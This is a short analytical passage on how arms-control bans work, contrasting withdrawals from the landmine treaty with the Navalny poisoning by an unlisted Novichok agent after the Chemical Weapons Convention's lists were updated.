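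Changes within a single ban can be more informative than comparisons between bans. The five withdrawals from the landmine treaty are fairly good evidence that states' interests can matter more than a ban's wording, because the threat from Russia had grown while the treaty's definition of a mine stayed the same.

It is harder to find a case in which a ban's wording changed and the interest stayed the same. The closest may be the poisoning of Alexei Navalny with an unlisted Novichok, soon after related agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The attacker may have had other reasons for choosing that agent, but if the aim was to avoid the lists, the new wording changed which poison the attacker used without preventing the attack.
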